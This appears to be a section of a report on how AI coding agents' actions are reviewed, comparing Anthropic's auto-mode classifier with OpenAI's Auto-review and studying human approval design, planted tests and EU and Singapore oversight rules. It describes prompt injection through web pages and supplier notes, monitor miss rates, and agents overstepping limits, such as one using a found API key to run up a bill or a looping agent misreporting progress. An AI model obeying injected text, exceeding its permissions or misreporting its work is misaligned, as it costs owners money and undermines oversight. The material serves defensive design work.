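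5. If the second answer is also "block", the harness refuses the action and the agent looks for another way to continue.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also withholds tool results, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. The classifier checks what a command would do, so an agent can't hide a deletion by putting the command in a script first.

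Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes two kinds of rule for the classifier. A "soft" rule blocks an action unless the user has asked for that exact action. For example, the agent may overwrite the project's shared history if the user specifically asks for that, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". A "hard" rule applies no matter what the user has asked for. The built-in hard rule forbids sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

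A hard rule is meant to block an action every time, but it can fail because a model still has to recognise the forbidden action. In March, before Anthropic announced the hard rules, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. For a firm ban, the owner needs a deny rule, which ordinary code applies before the classifier runs.

### Why repeated blocks go to a person

Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic describes this as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. Repeated blocks can also mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems and is blocking ordinary work. A person can tell which is happening, but the classifier would probably make the same decision again.

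It makes sense to treat three blocks in a row as a warning. The classifier wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions, so if those errors were independent, it would wrongly block three harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million times. Real errors aren't independent, since an agent often retries much the same step, but a run of three still suggests something specific is wrong. At a 0.4% error rate, the classifier would raise twenty false alarms in about 5,000 harmless actions.

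An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total, so the limit of twenty total blocks catches an agent that mixes blocked steps with allowed ones and never reaches three in a row. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. If Claude Code has no user to ask, the harness refuses the action and lets the agent continue with other work.

### Auto mode and spending

The default rules that Anthropic lists cover deletion, disclosure, access rights and changes to shared or live systems, but none of them limits spending. An agent that starts five large servers might break one of those rules, for example if the classifier classifies the servers as a production system, but not because they cost $272 an hour.

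One of auto mode's defaults may even make overspending easier. It lets an agent read a .env file, where programmers often keep keys, and send a key to the service it belongs to. Agents usually need to do this for their work. But in July 2026, a coding agent did something similar when it found an OpenAI key in its working folder and ran up a bill of about $453. Auto mode might well have allowed the calls it made with that key.

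An owner can add a rule in plain language, such as a ban on servers that cost more than $1 an hour. The new rule replaces every built-in rule of that kind unless the owner also includes a word that keeps the defaults, so an owner who tries to control spending could accidentally permit mass deletions. The classifier doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so it can't track how much the agent has spent. The owner's software can give it the running total in a note attached to a call's result, because the classifier does receive these notes. A meter with a fixed limit is still more reliable, since adding up money doesn't require judgement.

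### How often auto mode is wrong

The March tests show what the second look in step 4 achieves and what it costs.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look prevents 810 needless blocks per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also makes the classifier miss about three times as many data leaks. Anthropic accepted this because an agent that gets blocked on one harmless step in twelve would be tiresome to use. The better balance for spending depends on the amount. A needless block is a minor nuisance when a $3,000 purchase is at stake, so an owner could reasonably want the stricter setting for large payments and the looser one for everything else.

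Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later helped Anthropic reduce the miss rate from 12% to 7% in tests with artificial attacks. Anthropic warns that this rate doesn't apply to ordinary work, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer story, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could explain the figure unless Gusto's sessions are shorter than 26 actions, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

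Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is more useful because it measures harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

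The groups were not randomised, and differences in flagging alone could produce the gap. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 40 of them, the modes would be equally safe. But if the safety software flagged all 40 harmful sessions in each mode, plus 595 harmless manual sessions and 1,627 harmless auto mode sessions, the rates would still be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so this explanation is possible, though nothing suggests it is correct.

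A better comparison may now be possible, because Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. Comparing harm before and after that date among users who had never chosen a mode themselves would remove much of the self-selection. Model changes over the same weeks could still distort the result.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. The agent works freely inside the sandbox, and a second agent decides whether to allow actions outside it. OpenAI calls this Auto-review.

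Trębacz and colleagues illustrate auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent took 9,280 inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those seven cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have produced 720 requests to the user, 240 times as many. Most of the reduction came from the reviewer's approvals, but without the sandbox the reviewer would have had to judge all 10,000 actions.

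| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that reach the reviewer | All except reads, edits in the project and actions with a matching rule | Those that need permission to leave the sandbox |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, project instructions and most tool calls | User's messages, relevant tool calls and results, and the agent's visible messages |
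| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| Actions refused | 0.4% of harmless tool calls | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The miss rates don't show that Codex has the better reviewer, because each company wrote its own test and OpenAI's cases were artificial. Comparing what the reviewers read is more informative. Codex's reviewer sees the results of tool calls, so it could notice a price or a server that is already running, but hostile text in those results can also reach it. When Anthropic tried giving its classifier tool results as well, the classifier got worse at spotting overeager actions.

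Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test Codex and Claude Code with instructions hidden in web pages and other content. Codex followed the hidden instructions in 19.03% of attempts without a reviewer and 5.83% with Auto-review. The reviewer stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, well short of the 99.3% that OpenAI measured on its own artificial cases. No attack succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models followed the hidden instructions in only 0.09% of attempts without a reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode added.

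Whether an agent's spending gets reviewed depends on what the sandbox allows. Codex's usual settings block network access, so a call to a paid service has to go to the reviewer. If the owner opens the network to save time, the sandbox allows those calls and nobody reviews them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a policy aimed at leaks, searches for passwords, weakened security and destructive actions. Wasteful spending isn't among the main categories, though owners can add to the policy.

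OpenAI advises owners with too many reviews to first add specific folders or narrow commands to the sandbox, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer still checks and may refuse again. This is a good model for spending, because an exception for one $50 purchase doesn't become a standing permission.

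### Can an automated reviewer replace the person?

The argument for replacing human approval with software starts from the 1,053-tester study, in which software stopped 89% of the dangerous commands and people stopped 13.6%. Software also costs little per check and doesn't become less reliable over many checks. If human review adds almost no protection, approval requests only waste time and encourage people to turn off every protection.

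The argument holds for most actions, and the expected-cost rule shows how far it extends. Suppose 500 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and an automated reviewer misses 17% of those and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. It allows 99,187 actions, of which 85, or about 0.086%, are harmful. If a person catches 80% of those 85 and each request costs $2, asking is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds about $2,900, compared with $500 without the automated reviewer. The $375 transcription job is far below the $2,900 threshold.

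This calculation assumes that a person is as likely to catch what the software missed as anything else. If both overlook the same things, the person's review is less useful. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode had let through, and at that catch rate the threshold is about $47,000.

An automated reviewer can also share the agent's blind spots. Wang and colleagues call it circular to guard one language model with another, since text that misleads the first may mislead the second. The two can also make the same mistake without any misleading text. If the agent overestimates and requests five large servers for a network scan, a reviewer trained on similar material may accept the estimate. Restricting what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic does, helps against persuasion but not against a shared misconception.

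Neither model has the information that the owner has $200 left this month unless somebody provides it. A spending reviewer could easily treat "finish this by Friday, whatever it takes" as consent. Errors of this kind caused most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined. Wang and colleagues argue that only people can supply their own intentions. They reported in April 2026 that none of 21 products they examined relied on a model alone. Auto mode and Auto-review have since made that finding less representative of the industry, but the point about intentions still holds. People can often state their intentions in advance, through a budget or a plan, instead of answering a request in the middle of the work.

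Another objection to letting a model approve actions is that people remain accountable for them. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens", and he checks each step himself when an agent works on live infrastructure. The owner pays the bill no matter which model approved the purchase. A signed mandate at least records what the owner agreed to, whereas a log of automatic approvals records only that a model didn't block the action. But responsibility doesn't make people attentive, and a person who approves nearly everything protects the company very little, even if they can be blamed afterward. The accountable person may do more good by setting the limits than by approving individual requests.

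Anthropic doesn't recommend replacing human review entirely. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its engineers wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every request carefully. This advice seems to conflict with the company's finding that people miss most dangerous commands. Both could be right if people read a few serious requests much more carefully than the testers read their prompts. That is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't tested it. Some of its customers already reserve certain actions for human review. At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, personally checks the comments that Claude writes on colleagues' code.

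Owners can keep a person involved in Claude Code by adding an ask rule, for example for any command that creates a server. According to the documentation, the first matching step decides, so the request goes to the person instead of the classifier. A careless owner who adds such a rule could therefore have less protection for the most expensive actions than for cheaper ones. It would be safer if the classifier checked the action first and the person were then asked about whatever it allowed. With that order and an attentive operator, the DN42 agent's first deployment would still have needed approval, because a day of unnoticed charges put about $6,500 at risk.

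## What makes an approval a real review

Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 15 ask a person to approve individual actions while the agent works. An approval protects the owner only if the same person would have refused a bad request. For that, four conditions have to hold:

- The reviewer has the facts that would distinguish a mistake from a sound action, and understands them.
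- The reviewer has time to consider them.
- The reviewer can refuse without undue cost.
- The reviewer answers for the result, including both the losses they let through and the good work they block.

The last condition needs both halves because a reviewer criticized only for losses does best to refuse everything, while one criticized only for delays does best to approve everything.

### Three reviewers who fall short

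An engineer woken at 3 am by an approval request knows the system, has authority over it and will have to explain the bill in the morning. But if her phone shows only "limit exceeded", she lacks the facts to judge the request. Although the agent can wait, she will want to decide quickly so she can go back to sleep. Her answer will probably depend on what happens if she refuses. If refusing throws away three hours of computing, she is likely to approve. If the harness saves the agent's progress and waits until 9 am, she can refuse easily and safely.

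A manager who can't read commands may learn nothing from an approval request, even with plenty of time, complete freedom to refuse and responsibility for the budget. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, a case study in IMDA's framework, adds a plain-language explanation to complex commands. In one example, the explanation states that a command to make a compressed copy of a database won't change the original. This helps if it's true, but the manager can't check it against the command. If the agent wrote the explanation, the manager is relying on the agent they are supposed to check. IMDA advises companies to make sure reviewers have the expertise to judge the actions. A company could ask the manager whether a job is worth $3,000 and ask an engineer whether the command does that job.

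The third reviewer works for a company that expects 100 answers an hour. At 30 seconds each, 100 approvals take 50 minutes. If every refusal needs a written explanation that takes five minutes, the reviewer can refuse only two requests an hour without missing the target. If the reviewer approves a third bad request, any loss comes out of another department's budget. IMDA suggests that reviewers write a justification before either approving or rejecting a high-risk action, so a refusal takes no more effort than an approval. The company should also drop the target.

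### A poor and a good request for the same spike

A shop's customer-service agent normally costs about $40 on a weekday, or $4 an hour over a ten-hour day. At 2 pm on a Wednesday, it starts checking delivery addresses with a paid service, gets an error and keeps retrying. The harness puts it on hold at 2:13 pm. A poor confirmation request might read:

> The agent has exceeded its API usage limit and needs to continue its task. Approve or deny?

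A good one would read:

> The customer-service agent is on hold. You asked it to check the delivery addresses for today's 38 orders. It has spent $19.20 since 2:00 pm, compared with about $0.90 normally for that time on a weekday. It made 640 calls to the address service at 3 cents each, and every call returned the same error. If this continues, the projected total is about $360 by 6:00 pm. If you refuse, the address checks stop and the 38 orders wait, but other work continues and the agent deletes nothing. You can stop the address checks, allow $50 more before the agent asks again, or see the last ten calls.

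The first request would look the same if a successful product launch were keeping the agent busy. The second lets someone with no technical knowledge see that 38 orders shouldn't need 640 lookups. It also removes the fear that a refusal will break something, a common reason for approving.

The $50 option limits how much a wrong approval can cost. At $90 an hour, $50 lasts 33 minutes, whereas an open-ended approval could cost another $340 by 6 pm. The reviewer should stop the checks in this case, but a limited approval would make sense if the spike had a plausible cause that the reviewer couldn't yet confirm. IMDA similarly says that letting a person edit a plan may be more productive than asking for a yes or no.

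The harness should take the amounts and the cause from its own meter and log, because an agent stuck in a loop may mistakenly report that it is making progress.

### Experiments on the design of requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the content of a request matters. Its main example is an agent that is allowed to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this step has no reason to refuse.

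The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four designs, 20 to each. Every volunteer answered 12 requests, of which six were harmful.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
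| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last design, a sentence above the buttons said that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. This wasn't labeled a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the agent's actions with the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The better arrangement reduced harmful approvals by a further 8.3 percentage points, but that may be chance. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The results only partly support IMDA's recommendation of short requests over long logs. The full log took more than twice as long to review as the short description, but people who had it approved far fewer harmful requests. A short request is a good idea if it keeps the facts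 that matter.

People also refused more harmless actions when requests were fuller. Compared with the short description, the last design raised the catch rate from 45% to about 76%, but it took 17 seconds longer and added almost six percentage points of mistaken refusals. Under the expected-cost rule, the last design is worthwhile when a harmful action could lose more than about $560, assuming that one action in 200 is harmful, reviewers are paid $60 an hour and each mistaken refusal costs $10. If a mistaken refusal costs $100, the threshold rises to about $3,900. Both figures are rough because the difference in mistaken refusals was only seven requests out of 120.

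These catch rates are unlikely to hold in daily work. Half of the requests were harmful, which gave the volunteers a strong reason to read them. Each session lasted about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through a month in which nearly all requests are harmless. Vance and colleagues found that warnings lose their effect more slowly when they vary. A request that describes a different consequence each time might therefore hold attention better than a fixed text, but that needs a longer test.

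The last design had no advantage over the plain log when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. The consequence statement also has to be right. It always was in the experiment, but the software meant to find the consequences missed 13 of 120 violations when Hossain and colleagues tested it. In those cases, a reviewer might see a clear, well-organised request that lacks the crucial fact. The researchers also cite an earlier display that helped people find agents' errors faster but increased their false confidence.

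### When a second approver helps

Two approvers can catch more harmful requests than one if they check independently. If each catches 60% and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. When each answer costs $2 and one action in 200 is harmful, the second approval is worth its cost if a harmful action could cause a loss of more than about $1,670.

The benefit of a second approver can disappear if the two rely on each other. The first may assume that someone else will check, and the second that someone already has. If this lowers each one's catch rate from 60% to 35%, the pair catches about 58%, slightly less than one careful person, and takes twice the effort. In this example, the pair does better than one careful person only if each catches more than about 37%.

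A second approver is most useful when the two people know different things. If an agent asks to rent five large servers, a finance manager knows how much budget is left and an engineer knows how many servers the job needs. Each should get a specific question and answer it without seeing the other's reply, because someone who reads "already approved by Maria" is more likely to agree. Requiring two approvals also protects against a dishonest employee or a thief who has taken over one approver's account. The second approval adds little when both people receive the same incomplete request.

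When a high-risk AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it (European Commission, *Article 14*). Exceptions are possible in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule doesn't cover spending approvals, but separate verification matters for them too.

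### Refusal rates and response times

IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, since a low rate may mean that they approve everything automatically. The rate can show whether a type of request is worth keeping, but a low rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, and neither does Claude Code's 97% approval rate.

Suppose reviewers answered 600 requests to buy reports costing up to $50 and refused none of them. The true refusal rate is then probably below 0.5%, so each request prevents an average loss of at most 25 cents, while the interruption costs $2. The owner should stop requiring approval for these purchases. With the same record for $10,000 transfers, each request could still prevent an average loss of up to $50, so the owner should keep requiring approval for them.

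When an approval request is dropped because nobody ever refused it, its replacement should depend on why nobody refused. If reviewers would have caught 80% of bad purchases, the lack of refusals means bad purchases are rare, and a limit on total spending is enough. If they would have caught only 5%, as many as one purchase in ten could still be bad, so the owner needs a stricter control, such as a short list of reports the agent may buy.

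Response times are useful mainly at the extremes. The good request above has just under 100 words, so someone who approves it after two seconds can't have read it. IMDA treats short times as a possible sign of fatigue or of too much trust in the agent. But a long time doesn't show that the reviewer read carefully, because they may have been away from the screen, and people who know they are being timed can wait before they click. Hossain's volunteers also took longer with the plain log than with the consequence statement, but made no better decisions.

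IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. This can reveal a careless reviewer on a careful team, but if nearly everyone clicks "approve", the outlier may be the only person reading the requests.

### Planted test requests

Planted requests, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, measure the catch rate directly. Airport security has used this method, called threat image projection, for more than two decades. Software inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener it was a test.

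An agent's harness can test reviewers by showing them a harmful request that the agent never made. One test might propose a sixth server for a job that needs only one, at the normal price per server. This is harder to catch than an obviously destructive command and closer to the mistakes that run up bills. The harness should reveal each test immediately after the answer, so that a reviewer who refuses it doesn't waste time investigating. Approving a test should never set off a real action.

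Tests give reviewers practice and make bad requests less rare, which may help them stay alert. But if one request in 20 is a test, a reviewer who answers 40 requests a day gets two tests, which take $4 worth of time.

A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 test requests scores 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. A company with few requests should combine results from several reviewers before changing a threshold, and shouldn't judge individuals on a handful of tests.

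Planted requests also test only for the kinds of harm their designer thought of. If the tests always involve servers, reviewers may learn to watch for servers and miss a duplicate subscription. They may also learn to recognise the tests by their wording. The owner can reduce this problem by basing tests on the company's own past incidents. The owner also needs to check how reviewers handle harmless requests, since a reviewer who refuses everything passes every test.

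### What official texts ask for

Only the European rules in the table are law, and the parts on human oversight don't apply yet.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Companies that develop high-risk AI systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use those systems | Yes, from the same dates |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | No |
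| Singapore's SAFR framework | Financial institutions | No |

Both articles were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for systems listed in the Act's Annex III and August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III and lists recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure among its subjects. An agent that screens job applicants may therefore fall under Article 14, but one that rents servers to scan a hobby network almost certainly doesn't, however much it spends.

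Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the risk, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on it too much. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

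These duties cover the reviewer's information and power to refuse better than they cover the reviewer's time or the consequences of refusing. Neither article mentions how long a reviewer should have. A company that judges its reviewers on speed might claim to comply, though a regulator could reply that the reviewers lack the necessary support. The articles also don't require a confirmation request before every important action.

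Compliance is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional methods can't easily assess whether oversight is effective, and mentions awareness of over-reliance as one of the requirements. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but not that the person beside it would press it in time. Planted requests would give the inspector some evidence of whether that person would.

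Singapore's framework is more specific about auditing and lists three measures: override rates, response times and outlying reviewers. It also recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy. The three measures are sensible but incomplete, because none of them uses requests with a known right answer.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) in July 2026, having developed it with banks and financial technology companies. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

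SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes its four parts: a check of the agent's identity, a store of rules, an engine that applies them, and a log that reveals tampering. The engine can deny an action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed under observation. The log records every decision, so an auditor could use it to find types of request that nobody ever refuses.

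According to Fintech News Singapore, an institution can have the agent produce a record before each action or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's calls to outside services. The gateway is better for spending because it intercepts the actual purchase call, provided the agent has no other route to the seller. A faulty agent may misdescribe a purchase or leave it out of the record.
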